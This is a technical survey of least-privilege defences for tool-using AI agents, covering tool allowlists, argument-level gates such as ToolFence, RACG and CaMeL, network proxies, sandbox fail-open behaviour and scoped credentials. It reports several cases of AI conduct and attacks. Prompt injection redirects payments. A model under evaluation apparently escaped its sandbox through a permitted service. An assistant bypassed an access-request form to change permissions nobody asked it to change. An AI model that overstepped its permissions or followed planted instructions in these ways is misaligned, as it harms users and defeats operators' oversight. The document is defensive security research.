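Uppala (2026), in *Prompts Don't Protect*, compared hiding tools from an agent with telling it not to use them. He built a registry of 507 tools in the format of the Model Context Protocol, modelled on services such as Stripe and GitHub, and labelled each with a domain such as payments, messaging or analytics. He wrote 200 tasks in which an agent authorized for one domain receives a request from another. In one task, someone claiming to be the chief financial officer tells an analytics agent to override the access controls and refund $5,000.

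The tasks fell into four groups of 50: direct requests, requests that only implied the forbidden action, false claims of authority, and harmless requests that led up to a forbidden one. Uppala ran every task on three models under three conditions. In the first, the model received all the tools from both domains with no guidance. In the second, it received the same tools and a prompt that listed the authorized ones by name and forbade the rest. In the third, it received only the authorized tools, because a proxy, a program between the agent and the tools, filtered the list according to the agent's role. Each model received between 71 and 182 tools when the list was unfiltered.

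The table gives the share of tasks in which the model chose an unauthorized tool, with 95% intervals for the prompted condition.

| Model | No guidance | Authorized list in the prompt | Proxy removes the tools |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen 2.5 7B | 48.5% | 37.0% (30.5–43.9%) | 0% |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 66.0% | 4.0% (1.8–7.7%) | 0% |
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 68.5% | 11.5% (7.4–16.9%) | 0% |

The abstract of Uppala's paper attributes the range of 48 to 68% to models that were told not to use the tools, but the results show that it comes from models given no guidance. Those models could not have known that a tool was off limits, so the left-hand column measures how attractive the forbidden tool was and is weak evidence of disobedience.

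The prompted column shows how well each model followed the list when it was in the prompt, and the models differed widely. Llama nearly always kept to the list and Qwen mostly ignored it, although both are small open-weight models. Haiku did worst on tasks with claims of authority, choosing a forbidden tool in 96% of them without guidance and 22% with the list in the prompt. Qwen did worst on implied requests, choosing a forbidden tool in 58% of them with the list. Llama and Haiku made no unauthorized calls in the tasks that built up to a forbidden request.

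However, Uppala's setup forced the models to call a tool. A model that recognized a request as forbidden couldn't decline it, and could obey the list only by calling an authorized tool that didn't fit the task, which probably raised the rates. In a follow-up, he let the models answer without a tool and gave them 100 requests that their authorized tools could not satisfy. With the list in the prompt, Haiku made no tool call in 99% of cases, Qwen in 35% and Llama in 13%. These requests were different from the original 200, so the results don't show how Haiku would have handled those if it could decline, but its 11.5% may well be due in large part to not having that option.

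Uppala says that the zeros hold by construction. A model can't select a tool that isn't on its list, so he could have filled in that column without running any tasks. The proxy checks the agent's role again when a call arrives, in case the model invents a tool's name or copies one from text it has read. For calls that pass through the proxy, the guarantee therefore holds for any model, however poor its judgment. It still depends on correct tool labels, a correct table of roles and a trustworthy system for issuing the agents' credentials.

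An allowlist doesn't control how an agent uses the tools it keeps. A payments agent may still refund the wrong customer, and an agent with a shell may reach the payment service without going through the proxy. Uppala adds that the proxy offers no protection if the agent can hand the job to another agent with broader permissions. Removing a tool also doesn't ensure that the model will decline a job it can't do without that tool. In the follow-up with the proxy in place, Llama still called a tool for 71% of the impossible requests.

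Uppala also gave the models 140 legitimate requests. The proxy refused none of the authorized calls they attempted. Llama completed 73.6% of the requests with the full list of tools and 82.1% with the filtered one, while Qwen's completion rate fell from 59.3% to 48.6%. Haiku completed fewer than 20% under every condition, which suggests that the tasks or the scoring did not suit it. On a single machine, the proxy added about 1.5 milliseconds to a typical request for the list of tools.

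### Allowlists against denylists

An allowlist follows Saltzer and Schroeder's principle of fail-safe defaults, and a denylist violates it. If the programmer forgets to put her code formatter on an allowlist, a prompt soon reminds her, but if she leaves a database-deletion command off a denylist, the agent can delete the database before she notices the mistake.

A denylist also requires its author to think of every dangerous command in advance. The designers of CTSS couldn't do this for the instructions of a single processor, and a shell gives an agent far more options. Vinay Thakker, the chief technology officer of KloudStax, makes this argument in Help Net Security's *The first ten lines of a command policy for AI coding agents*: "a coding agent will always find the command you didn't think to forbid." His policy allows the project's build, test, lint and format tools, read-only git commands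 and edits inside the repository, and requires the agent to ask permission for anything else. This is a practitioner's opinion, and he offers no measurements to support it.

Thakker still considers a short list of deny rules a reasonable way for a team to start. Deny rules also remain useful alongside an allowlist, because a person who has approved forty harmless commands may approve the forty-first without reading it. A deny rule blocks force pushes even when she isn't paying attention, and in Claude Code it applies in every permission mode.

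The main drawback of an allowlist is that it interrupts the user. Agents compose new commands all the time, and the user has to decide on each one that the list doesn't cover. When a programmer tells Claude Code not to ask again about a shell command, the saved rule applies to all later sessions in that repository, so the list grows each time she does this to avoid more prompts. Anthropic also documents a setup in which she allows all shell commands and adds a hook that rejects a few of them. This amounts to a denylist for shell commands, and any dangerous command the hook doesn't check for will run.

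## Permissions fitted to the task and the argument

A rule that allows a tool by name allows every call to that tool. Suppose a bank customer's agent has a `send_money` tool, which takes a recipient and an amount. She asks the agent to pay a $100 bill, so the tool has to be on the allowlist. The agent can now send any amount to anyone, and a line of text planted in an email may be enough to redirect the payment.

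This gap is common. *Capability Gates Are Not Authorization* (2026) audited frameworks for building agents and found that they ship with controls over which tools an agent has but don't authorize each call. "Skills", packages of instructions and scripts that an agent loads for a particular kind of work, can also have excess permissions. *SkillScope* (2026) covered 68,312 published skills and confirmed that 6,590, nearly one in ten, had more privilege than the task needed.

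*Authorization Architectures for Tool-Using AI Agents* (2026) lists five levels at which a developer can apply least privilege: the tools an agent can see, the tools it can call at the current step, the arguments of each call, the data each call returns, and the authority the agent gives a sub-agent. The redirected payment goes wrong in the call's arguments, since the tool is correct and only the recipient has changed.

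### Where an argument's value comes from

Fixed rules, such as a $500 cap or a list of approved recipients, can restrict some arguments. They don't help with a bill from a new company, because nobody could have listed that recipient in advance. The gate can instead check where the value came from. The customer may have typed the account number herself, or it may come from a record the bank controls, such as her saved payees. Or the agent may have taken it from an email or a web page, where an outsider could have written it.

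A gate has to accept some values from outside. If the customer writes "pay the bill in bill-december-2023.txt", the agent has to take the account number from that file. A website may email her a code and tell her to enter it on the next page, and an agent that ignores all outside instructions can't finish logging in. The policy therefore has to state which sources are acceptable for each argument. Wang, Zhang and colleagues (2026) make the general point in *From Agent Traces to Trust* that a tool's output can influence a decision without justifying it.

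### How ToolFence checks a payment

Li, Cao and Xiao (2026), in *ToolFence*, describe a gate that builds such a policy for each request.

1. A model classifies the available tools from descriptions that the operator has reviewed. It labels each tool's effect, such as "read" or "financial", and marks the arguments that matter for security.
2. A separate model call reads the user's request and the reviewed tool list, and writes the permissions that the task needs. It sees no emails, web pages or tool results, so text planted there can't affect the policy.
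3. Ordinary code replaces any effect label in the policy with the one from the reviewed list. The model can't widen a permission by calling a payment a harmless read.
4. The agent starts work. A guard, which is a program that contains no model, compares each call with the policy before the tool runs.
5. If the policy lacks a permission for the call, a reviewing model decides whether the user's request justifies adding one.

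The policy classifies each argument as fixed, derived or free, according to where its value may come from. A fixed argument must equal an exact value from the request or from a trusted record. A derived argument must appear in the output of a named tool during the current session, and the guard refuses the call if that tool hasn't run. A free argument can take any value, because it doesn't affect security.

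If the customer asks the agent to pay $100 to BillPay, the policy contains one permission:

```
tool:       send_money
effect:     financial
recipient:  BillPay   (fixed, from the request)
amount:     100       (fixed, from the request)
uses:       1
```

The guard permits a call only when four conditions hold together:

correct stage of the task ∧ correct tool and effect ∧ every argument fits its source ∧ uses left > 0

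The agent proposes `send_money(BillPay, 100)`. The recipient and amount match the permission, and one use remains, so the guard reserves that use and runs the tool. Once the bank confirms the payment, the count drops to zero and an identical call would fail. If the connection breaks and nobody knows whether the money went out, the guard keeps the use reserved, which prevents the agent from paying twice.

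Now suppose the agent reads a planted message and proposes `send_money(Mallory, 100)`. The tool, effect and amount are correct, but the guard refuses the call because the recipient is not BillPay. The name Mallory is in the guard's record of tool outputs, so it can supply a value for a derived argument, but only the initial setup or an approved addition can create a permission. The agent receives the refusal as feedback and can still pay BillPay.

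A derived argument gets weaker protection. If the permission requires the recipient to come from the bill file, the guard can check that the file contained the account number but not that the bill is genuine, so anyone who can edit the file can choose the recipient.

### Results on AgentDojo

Li and colleagues tested ToolFence on AgentDojo, a widely used set of simulated office, chat, travel and banking tasks. *AgentDojo* (2024) introduced the benchmark with 97 ordinary user tasks and 629 security tests, each of which pairs a user task with an attacker's goal. The attacker's text appears in data that the agent reads during the task. A program checks the final state of the simulated accounts and files to determine whether the agent completed the user's task and whether the attack succeeded.

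For each model, the table gives the percentage of user tasks completed with no attack present, then the percentage of attacks that succeeded, averaged over six wordings of the planted text. The tool filter is a simpler defence in which a model reads the request and picks the relevant tools, and the agent receives only those.

| Model | No defence | Tool filter | CaMeL | ToolFence |
|---|---|---|---|---|
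| Qwen3-max | 66.3 / 21.2 | 48.3 / 1.5 | 43.1 / 0.0 | 64.3 / 0.0 |
| Llama 3.3 70B | 59.8 / 15.5 | 42.3 / 2.1 | 37.1 / 0.0 | 57.5 / 0.0 |
| GPT-4.1-mini | 74.5 / 22.3 | 54.2 / 2.5 | 48.4 / 0.0 | 72.3 / 0.0 |
| Gemma 3 27B | 52.3 / 26.4 | 36.4 / 3.5 | 32.1 / 0.0 | 50.5 / 0.0 |

ToolFence stopped every attack and lowered task completion by about two percentage points. That is roughly two of the 97 tasks, which could easily be noise. When attacks were present, Qwen3-max completed more of the users' tasks with ToolFence (62.1%) than without it (55.2%), presumably because fewer attacks diverted it. All four models are much weaker than the strongest models of 2026, so these figures may not apply to current agents.

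The tool filter ignores arguments, but it looks surprisingly good at stopping attacks because most of AgentDojo doesn't test arguments. Li and colleagues sorted the benchmark's 629 pairs and found 524 in which the attacker needs a tool that the user's task doesn't, and only 85 in which the attacker uses the same tools with different arguments. (The other 20 fit neither group.) Banking tasks account for 42 of the 85. An average over the whole benchmark therefore understates the damage an attacker can do through a permitted payment tool.

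Removing argument checks is a better way to test them. On Agent Security Bench, a benchmark that also plants false memories for the agent to recall later, attacks succeeded against Llama 45.4% of the time with no defence and 5.1% with ToolFence. With only the argument checks removed from ToolFence, the figure rose to 24.0%. The share of tasks completed under attack barely changed, at 45.0% against 44.3%.

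ToolFence was less effective against attacks designed for longer tasks. The next table shows Qwen3-max's results on the three other benchmarks, without and with ToolFence.

| Benchmark | Where the attack is | Attacks that succeeded | Tasks completed, no attack |
|---|---|---|---|
| Agent Security Bench | Tool results and stored memories | 40.2% → 4.2% | 71.5% → 67.2% |
| MCPTox | Descriptions of the tools themselves | 38.1% → 6.1% | 67.2% → 65.4% |
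| AgentLAB | Several records read over a long task | 76.3% → 29.4% | 62.4% → 61.1% |

In AgentLAB, the attacker spreads the instructions over search results, emails and calendar entries so that the harmful step looks like a necessary part of the work. The reviewing model may then approve a permission that is too broad. None of the four benchmarks focuses on cases like the emailed login code, where an outsider's instruction is legitimate. AgentDyn includes helpful instructions from third parties, according to *StepGuard* (2026), so it would have been a harder test of whether ToolFence refuses useful work.

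### Risk-Aware Causal Gating

ToolFence checks a call after the agent has proposed it. *Capability Minimization as a Safety Primitive* (Iyer and Suresh Babu, 2026) proposes Risk-Aware Causal Gating (RACG), which works earlier by changing the list of tools the agent sees at every step. RACG shows a risky tool only when the task needs that tool next and the user or a trusted check has authorized it.

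Each tool comes with a description of the facts it needs, the facts it produces, its risk level and the facts that authorize its use. RACG searches for a sequence of tools that leads from the current state to the goal, and scores each sequence:

score = Σ cost + λ · Σ risk

RACG scores each sequence of tool calls and picks the one with the lowest score. Each call adds 1 plus λ times the tool's risk, which is 0 if the tool only reads, 1 if it makes a reversible change, and 4 if it does something irreversible or visible to outsiders, such as sending an email. Suppose a shortcut takes one call to a tool with risk 4, while a safe route takes three read-only calls. The shortcut scores 1 + 4λ and the safe route scores 3, so RACG takes the safe route when λ is above 0.5.

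RACG then gates the next tool in the sequence. For the request "Reply to Dana's budget email and send it", the agent has to search for the email, read it, draft a reply and send it. The sending tool stays hidden until the tool that reads the email sets the fact `recipient_confirmed` from verified metadata. If the user only asks for a summary of the email, the sending tool never appears. When no trusted step can supply a missing authorization, RACG keeps the tool hidden and requests user intervention.

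Iyer and Suresh Babu wrote their own benchmark, RiskGate, with 100 simulated tools and 182 tasks. Their main test replaced the language model with a simple program that followed any planted instruction if the tool it named was visible, so the test represents a worst case.

| Tools shown | Tasks completed | Unauthorized risky tools shown, per task | Attacks that succeeded |
|---|---|---|---|
| All | 100% | 76.16 | 100% |
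| Those that can run now | 100% | 3.11 | 75% |
| Those needed next | 100% | 0.11 | 25% |
| RACG, λ = 0.5 | 89% | 0 | 0% |
| RACG, λ = 2 | 100% | 0 | 0% |

In Iyer and Suresh Babu's results, raising the penalty λ improved task success without increasing attacks, although they present λ as trading task success against safety. Attacks and unauthorized tools stayed at zero for every value of λ, because the gate hides unauthorized tools whatever the penalty. At λ = 0.5, the search still chose the risky shortcut on some tasks, the gate blocked it, and the agent got stuck. With a larger penalty, the search took the authorized route and the agent finished every task. The average number of risky tools visible at each step rose slightly, from 0.15 to 0.18, all of them authorized, and the tool descriptions sent to the agent grew by about 9% per task.

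They also ran seven language models, including Claude Opus 4 and GPT-OSS 120B, on 80 of the tasks. With RACG, no attack succeeded against any model. When the models saw every tool needed next, authorized or not, attacks succeeded in exactly 25% of trials for all seven. That is the share of tasks the researchers gave a risky shortcut, and they forced models to choose a tool where the service supported it. The result therefore confirms that the filter works, as Uppala's zeros did for his proxy, but is little evidence about the models.

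RACG depends on keeping outsiders from creating the facts that authorize tool access. When the researchers let planted text set `recipient_confirmed` and similar facts, attacks succeeded in 25% of trials, the same rate as without the gate. RACG also doesn't check arguments, so once the agent has legitimately gained access to `send_money`, RACG would let it pay Mallory.

### Progent, MiniScope and CaMeL

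Three systems from 2025 had already tried to fit permissions to a task. They differ in who decides the policy and what they compare it with.

| System | Who writes the policy | What the system checks |
|---|---|---|
| Progent | A developer or user, or a model for each request | The tool and its arguments |
| MiniScope | An optimizer, from the services' own permission lists | The permissions attached to the agent's access |
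| CaMeL | A model writes the plan from the request, and separate security policies govern the data | The origin of each value and where it may go |

In Progent, people write rules that allow or forbid a tool under stated conditions on its arguments, and choose what happens after a refusal. *Progent* (2025) also describes an automated version, in which the developer supplies general rules and a model adds others based on the user's request. As the agent works, the model checks whether a tool's result calls for a change to the rules. *Extending the Formalism and Theoretical Foundations of Cryptography to AI* (2026) warns that planted text in a result may cause the model to loosen the policy. Handwritten rules avoid that danger, but people make mistakes in them, and Progent includes checks for type errors and overlapping conditions.

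MiniScope works with OAuth scopes, the named permissions that a service attaches to an access token, such as "read calendar". Some scopes contain others, since permission to edit a calendar usually includes permission to read it. According to *Incomparable Minima in Agent Tool Authorization* (2026), MiniScope uses this ordering and an optimization step to find the set of scopes that covers the task with the lowest total weight. *Incomparable Minima* objects that the MiniScope paper doesn't discuss whether this set is unique. One set might let an agent read a whole folder, and another might let it read all spreadsheets on the drive. If both cover the task and neither contains the other, the principle of least privilege doesn't determine which to grant, so the choice depends on how someone weighted the scopes.

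In CaMeL, a model that sees only the user's request writes a short program in a restricted form of Python, for example to read the bill, extract the account number and send the payment. A second model extracts values from untrusted text but can't call tools. An interpreter runs the program, labels each value with its origin and permitted readers, and checks those labels before every tool call. Planted text may change a value, but it can't add a step to the program. *Operationalizing CaMeL* (2025) explains that an ordinary sandbox isn't enough because, if it permits email, the agent can still send private data in a plausible message.

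Papers disagree about how much this design reduces task completion. *Can CaMeLs Talk?* (2026) describes the reduction on AgentDojo as comparatively modest, while Li and colleagues measured a drop of 20 to 26 percentage points. Li and colleagues ran CaMeL themselves, using the same model to write the program and read the untrusted text, and their fairly weak models may have written many faulty programs. They were also comparing CaMeL with their own system. On 200 AgentDojo cases with Qwen3-max, they measured an average time per task of 6.3 seconds with no defence, 10.3 with ToolFence and 81.7 with CaMeL.

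All of these designs work best when a tool has a narrow purpose and clearly labelled arguments. Christodorescu and colleagues note that CaMeL's approach assumes such tools. A coding agent's shell usually takes one line of text as its only argument, and the recipient of a `git push` is somewhere in that line. The gate has to parse the command before it can check the recipient, which brings back the problems of rules that match a command's text.

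### When the request is vague

A policy derived from a request can only be as precise as the request. "Fix the failing test" doesn't mention a ticket or a push, and a programmer might want both or neither. *Authorization Architectures for Tool-Using AI Agents* raises this objection to deriving permissions from natural language, and adds that a manipulated prompt may contain requests beyond what the user intended.

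ToolFence leans towards granting too little. It instructs the model that writes the policy to grant the minimum permissions and to require explicit evidence in the request for any action that changes something. In its example, "book a flight" authorizes booking a flight but not a hotel. The reviewing model then adds permissions as the need becomes clear.

The evidence suggests that this second stage is essential. On Agent Security Bench, Llama completed 44.3% of its tasks under attack with the full system, but only 35.8% when the researchers switched off additions to the policy. It completed 40.1% with no defence, so a policy fixed at the start would have blocked a good deal of legitimate work. The additions hardly affected security there, since attacks succeeded in 5.1% of cases with them and 4.8% without.

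Adding permissions brings back some risk, because the reviewing model decides after the agent has read untrusted text. ToolFence limits this risk by showing the reviewer where each argument must come from, but not its proposed value. For example, the reviewer might see that the agent requests permission for a payment whose recipient must come from the user, without seeing the account number. If the reviewer approves, the agent proposes the call again and the guard checks the real values. AgentLAB shows that the reviewer can still make mistakes over a long task.

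Users can also put a harmful value into the request themselves. In a separate test, Li and colleagues gave the guard 285 unauthorized calls, and it let through five. All five came from one banking task, in which the user's request listed the attacker's account as belonging to their "new landlord". The account number came from the user, so it passed a check on its origin. No policy derived faithfully from the request would catch this, though a bank's warning about unfamiliar recipients might.

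The same test included 227 legitimate calls, and the guard refused none of them. However, the researchers built these calls to match the permissions, so the result shows only that a correct permission lets the right call through. The test does not measure how often a vague request produces an incorrect permission.

### Permissions that combine across agents

Policies that are correct for each agent may still be unsafe when the agents work together. One agent might be able to read customer records but not send anything, while another can send email but not open the records. If they can exchange messages, the first can pass a record to the second, which can email it out. An attacker doesn't have to reach both agents directly. *Can CaMeLs Talk?* describes how instructions planted in a database can spread from the agent that reads them to another agent.

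Parisel (2026), in *A Theory of Least Autonomy in AI*, argues that least privilege is therefore insufficient, and proposes a way to find dangerous combinations before anyone runs the agents. The method places a company's resources in a tree of departments and measures the distance between any two:

distance = sensitivity × 2^−(2D + 1)

D is the tree depth of the smallest unit that contains both resources, and sensitivity runs from 1 to 2. In Parisel's invented company, Finance and Engineering both belong to Operations, which is at depth 1. The distance from a sensitive resource in one to a resource in the other is 1.75 × 1/8, or about 0.219. Two resources in different teams within Finance are about 0.055 apart.

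The method then looks for pairs of agents that can influence each other, either by messaging directly or by one writing to something the other reads. If a pair's permissions span at least a chosen distance, the method links the two agents. It raises a warning if the link also connects an agent that approves access with an agent that uses that access.

In one of Parisel's examples, one agent requests access to a release and another decides whether to grant it after reading a queue of evidence. The requesting agent can write to that queue. Each agent's permissions are well within the company's single-agent limit of 0.5, and a review of either agent alone would find nothing unusual. Together, the permissions let the requesting agent influence the decision about its own request, much as a user's file name steered Hardy's confused deputy.

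The objection is sound, but nobody yet knows how useful this method would be. The link between requester and approver has a span of 0.21875, exactly the threshold Parisel chose, so any higher threshold would remove the warning. The model treats reading a resource and deleting it as equally distant from everything else, and it ignores the order of events. Parisel offers the example as an illustration and doesn't measure how many warnings would be false in a real company.

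Runtime policies can limit part of the problem. In CapScope, the system that *Authority Is Not a String* (2026) describes, the harness sets a ceiling on permissions for the whole task before any agent reads the repository. An agent that delegates work proposes permissions for the sub-agent from within that ceiling. ToolFence lets agents share one count of permitted uses, so two agents can't each make a payment that is permitted only once. Both measures cover agents that work on one request. But Parisel's requester and approver may serve different users under separate policies, and a gate that checks each policy alone would have no grounds for refusing either agent's calls.

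## Limits on network destinations and credentials

NVIDIA's *Practical Security Guidance for Sandboxing Agentic Workflows and Managing Execution Risk* warns that the harness has no control over the programs that a permitted call starts. A list of tools therefore can't limit where those programs connect.

A program needs the operating system to open a network connection, so the operating system can apply the same limits to every program in a sandbox, however the program started. But its network rules mostly use numeric addresses, and people want to write rules about names such as gitlab.com. A common design therefore adds a proxy, a program that receives requests and forwards them. The operating system blocks every route out of the sandbox except the one to the proxy, and the proxy checks each request's destination against a list.

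An unwanted connection can leak data, such as source code. It can also make changes to a remote service if the agent has a credential (a password, key or token) that the service accepts. A list of destinations limits where the agent's programs can connect, and the credentials determine what they can do there.

### One request through the proxy

Codex has no network access by default. For its own staff, OpenAI replaces this default with a managed policy that allows expected destinations, blocks a few by name and requires approval for unfamiliar ones. Under this policy, an agent that runs `npm install` to fetch a missing library needs approval if the package registry is an unfamiliar destination.

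1. The npm program requests a connection to registry.npmjs.org, the public registry of JavaScript packages. The request goes to the proxy.
2. The proxy compares the domain with the denied list. If it matches, the proxy refuses the request, and no approval can reverse that.
3. The proxy compares the domain with the allowed list. If it matches, the proxy forwards the request without a prompt.
4. If the domain is on neither list, the request waits for approval, and the proxy forwards it only if approval comes.

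In OpenAI's published sample, the denied list contains pastebin.com, a site where anyone can post text. The allowed list contains a Microsoft login page and all subdomains of openai.com. The npm registry is on neither list, so the download waits.

GitLab's agent sandbox has no approval step. GitLab's *Remote execution environment sandbox* describes the protection for "flows", which are agent jobs that run on a server instead of the programmer's computer. A flow can always reach the machine it runs on, the GitLab site it belongs to and the service that directs it. Administrators and projects can allow other domains, and the sandbox blocks the rest.

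| Destination | OpenAI's sample policy | GitLab's default on gitlab.com |
|---|---|---|
| api.openai.com | Allowed | Refused |
| gitlab.com | Needs approval | Allowed |
| registry.npmjs.org | Needs approval | Refused |
| pastebin.com | Refused | Refused |

Asking about unfamiliar domains makes sense when a programmer is at her desk, but a flow on a server may have nobody to answer. NVIDIA favours asking, combined with a company denylist that users can't override. It also wants a new approval for every connection outside the allowlist, whereas OpenAI lets a user approve a type of action for a whole session. NVIDIA's rule is safer for each connection but produces more prompts. A short, accurate allowlist reduces the number of prompts under either rule.

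The list protects the team only if the agent can't change it. A GitLab project keeps its list in a file in the repository, where a coding agent works. GitLab's *Project-level Network Access Control for Remote Flows* states that branch protection and the merge approval process protect this file. Administrators can also make GitLab ignore the domains a project allows but still block those it denies. NVIDIA would bar agents from editing their own configuration files even when the user approves the edit.

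A domain list enforced in the sandbox doesn't limit tools that run outside it, such as those a Codex user adds through MCP. NVIDIA recommends putting the whole development environment in the sandbox, including the scripts that start MCP servers. It also advises teams to restrict which DNS servers can be used, because even a lookup sends information off the machine.

### When the sandbox can't start

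A gate fails open if it permits requests when its check can't run. GitLab's sandbox does this by default. It depends on a program called Anthropic Sandbox Runtime. If the job's software image doesn't include that program, or the program lacks the privileges it needs, the flow runs without the sandbox and GitLab puts a warning in the job's log. The domain lists, including any that an administrator has set, then have no effect, and the flow can reach any server its host machine can. GitLab chose this default so that flows would keep running.

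GitLab's "Don't run flows when the sandbox is unavailable" setting makes a job fail rather than run without the sandbox. A project can't turn this off in its own configuration file. GitLab acknowledges that the setting can't guarantee isolation for projects that supply their own software image or setup script, because those projects control which sandbox program runs. GitLab suggests adding a firewall on the host machine, which works whether or not the sandbox starts.

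If a gate fails closed, a fault in it can stop legitimate work. This can also happen in systems that don't fail closed. In June 2026, new and uncustomized projects couldn't start flows when sandboxing was active, according to GitLab's *Duo Agent Platform workflows fail to start* (2026). A change to the default configuration had made the flows depend on a type of long-lived connection that the sandbox's proxy didn't support. The fallback to an unprotected run didn't prevent the failure, presumably because the sandbox itself had started correctly.

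Saltzer and Schroeder's argument for fail-safe defaults supports failing closed here. Users noticed the June failure because their work stopped. When a flow runs unprotected, the work succeeds and only a log line records the problem, so a team could believe for months that its domain list was being enforced. Failing open is easier to defend where a firewall already restricts the host machine and the flow has no valuable credentials.

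### What a permitted service can reach or store

A domain allowlist controls only which services an agent can connect to directly. A permitted service may itself connect to databases or other companies' systems, and an agent that can influence the service may be able to use those connections. InfoQ's *GitLab Warns That AI Agent Sandboxes Are Only as Secure as Their Network Access* (2026) reports that in July 2026 an OpenAI model under evaluation left its sandbox through a permitted service and reached internal systems at Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and datasets. A team that adds a service to the allowlist therefore has to consider what the service can reach and how well its owners maintain it.

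Services also store what people send them. GitLab offers a list of more than 100 recommended domains for development work, including package registries, code hosts, and Amazon's and Google's storage services, where anyone can open an account. GitLab leaves the list off by default and warns that these destinations could be used to take data out of a company. A proxy that checks only the domain can't distinguish the team's own storage from a stranger's if both share a domain.

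Vinay Thakker, whose command allowlist appeared earlier, recommends in his interview with Help Net Security that companies list exact hosts instead of wildcards. He also recommends getting packages from an internal store instead of the public registries, so that the company can hold back new releases until someone has reviewed them. The internal store then becomes a permitted service too, and needs the same care as any other. Thakker doesn't think network controls can solve the harder case, in which an ordinary request to an approved host carries private data. Inspecting requests improves visibility, but an attacker needs only one variant that the inspection misses.

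He would set an agent's access by considering together whether it has private data, whether it reads material from people the company doesn't control, and whether it can send data out. An agent that browses the web but can't see anything internal can have broad access. One that reads customers' emails alongside customer records shouldn't have unrestricted outbound access, and its replies should go through a controlled channel.

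A coding agent often meets all three conditions, because it works on private code, reads issue reports from strangers and pushes branches. Removing any one condition would stop it from doing part of its job. Thakker would require an agent that has read untrusted content to get approval before it sends data out or takes an action with serious consequences. This is a milder version of the Multics rule, which would have limited the agent to the authority of whoever wrote that content.

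InfoQ recommends that sensitive services check each request themselves instead of trusting every one from a development environment. For example, a code server can give the agent a token that works only for the team's repository. All repositories on that server share a domain, so the proxy can't separate them by domain, but the server can block this token from writing to the others.

### The agent's own identity

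Services often can't treat an agent differently from its user because they can't tell the two apart when users share their passwords with agents or run agents under their own accounts. *Back to the Future*, a post by NIST, the US agency for technical standards, warns that this leaves no reliable record of who did what. It recommends giving each agent its own identifier, credentials and permissions, tied to the identity of the person or system that operates it.

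Thakker's rule for which identity to use depends on whose work the agent is doing. An agent that sorts support tickets works for the business and doesn't belong to any one employee, so it acts only under its own identity. It can read the queue and change labels and routing. An agent that changes infrastructure for an engineer also has its own identity, but each request carries the engineer's identity as well. The service then permits only what both of them may do:

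permitted actions = agent's permissions ∩ user's permissions

GitLab uses a composite identity for its flows, which allows only actions that both the user and the agent have permission to take. Suppose the programmer can delete repositories and open tickets in her own projects, and the agent's identity can open tickets in any project but can't delete anything. The composite identity can only open tickets in her projects. The agent can't delete a repository on her authority, and she can't use the agent to reach projects closed to her.

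The intersection can still be much wider than the task, such as when it would let the agent open twenty tickets though the programmer wanted one. NIST also expects the approach to be harder outside companies, because a shop's website has no control over a customer's agent and may be unable to tell it from the customer if she has shared her password. NIST adds that industry work on separate credentials for consumers' agents is at an early stage.

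### Tokens for one action and a short time

Many agents use an API key, a fixed string of characters that a service accepts as proof of permission. NIST objects that a key doesn't prove who is presenting it and usually gives access to everything the service offers. People also leave keys unprotected in configuration files and logs. An agent or intruder that finds one may be able to use it for years.

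A token that expires after a few minutes limits this damage. Thakker warns that the benefit disappears if a refresh token, which can obtain new access tokens, is stored beside it. The service can also bind a token to the program or machine that requested it, so a copy is useless elsewhere. NIST recommends a standard for this called Demonstrated Proof-of-Possession, under which the sender must prove it holds a matching secret key.

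Two extensions of OAuth, the common standard for giving a program limited access to a service, make tokens more precise. OAuth Token Exchange lets an agent obtain a token to act for a user under its own identity, with both identities recorded. Rich Authorization Requests let a program request one action on one resource instead of a broad permission such as "edit tickets". Put together for the programmer's ticket, the authorization might contain:

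```
user:      the programmer
agent:     her coding agent
service:   the issue tracker
action:    create a ticket in the project "shop"
expires:   in ten minutes
```

Biometric Update's *A verified user doesn't give an AI agent unlimited authority*, by the product manager Vivek Vuppala, shows why both identities matter. His team was testing an assistant that could file requests for access to company systems. A tester mentioned that a dashboard's owner was away and the deadline was the next day. The agent skipped the request form and tried to change the permissions directly, although nobody had told it to. If the agent had been using an administrator's account, the dashboard would have treated this overeager action as legitimate.

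Vuppala then describes a safer design, using an invented employee called Emily who wants to view a dashboard.

1. The system confirms from Emily's login who she is, and checks that she may request viewing access to this dashboard.
2. The agent shows her the exact request. When she confirms, the system records the agent, her account, the dashboard and one permitted action, which is to submit a single request for viewing access.
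3. The agent submits the request. The request system compares it with the record and accepts it once. A different dashboard or a higher level of access would need a new confirmation.
4. Emily asks the agent to skip the wait and grant the access itself. The agent tries, but the dashboard application identifies the caller as the assistant and refuses.
5. The designated approver agrees. A separate service, with a credential that the agent never sees, reads the details from the approved record and makes the change.

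Emily's login and confirmation in the fourth step are both genuine, but neither authorizes the agent to grant access. The application can enforce this because the agent has its own identity. The two OAuth extensions only carry the information, and Vuppala notes that the organization still has to decide what Emily may delegate. He supports his design with one anecdote and does not measure how often it would refuse legitimate requests.

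### A proxy that holds the secret

A short-lived token can still leak while it is valid. A credential proxy keeps the token away from the agent, so planted text can't cause the agent to reveal it. The agent sends its request without a credential. The proxy verifies which agent sent it, obtains a short-lived credential for that call, attaches it and forwards the request to the service. Some services accept only fixed API keys, and Thakker considers a proxy the only way to keep those keys from an agent.

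NVIDIA also recommends supplying secrets this way. Other products use simpler measures to keep credentials from the programs an agent runs. OpenAI stores Codex's login credentials in the operating system's protected keyring. GitLab's sandbox blocks the directory that usually holds a user's keys for remote machines, and passes in only the environment variables that the flow and its Git operations need. Measures like these might have stopped the agent in Dhuri's experiment from using a token it had found, but only if they had also covered the repository itself.

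A credential proxy can become a confused deputy, like Hardy's compiler. If it attaches the team's credential to any request the agent makes, text planted in a web page can lead the agent to delete a branch, even if the credential never leaks. Thakker says that a proxy concentrates an agent's authority rather than removing it. One proxy may serve dozens of agents, so a mistake in its rules can affect all of them.

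Before it attaches a credential, the proxy therefore has to check the agent's identity and whether the destination is on a list of allowed ones. The credential should permit only the actions that this agent needs. For the programmer's agent, the proxy could use a credential that can push to branches beginning with "fix-" but can't delete any. Thakker also warns against sharing one credential among all agents, because the service's logs then can't show which of them acted. He warns too against keeping the store of secrets on the same machine as the agent, because this only moves the secret to another place on that machine.

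### The Model Context Protocol's rules

An agent that opens a ticket through an MCP server raises the same problem, because the server sits between the agent and the issue tracker. A token that works on both could let a dishonest server act on the tracker in the programmer's name. Model Context Protocol's *Authorization Security Considerations* (2026), part of the revision dated 28 July 2026, sets out rules to prevent this:

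- The program that connects the agent to the server must name the server when it requests a token.
- The server must check that the token was issued for it, and reject any other.
- If the server then contacts the issue tracker, it must use a separate token from the tracker's own authorization system. It must not pass on the token it received.

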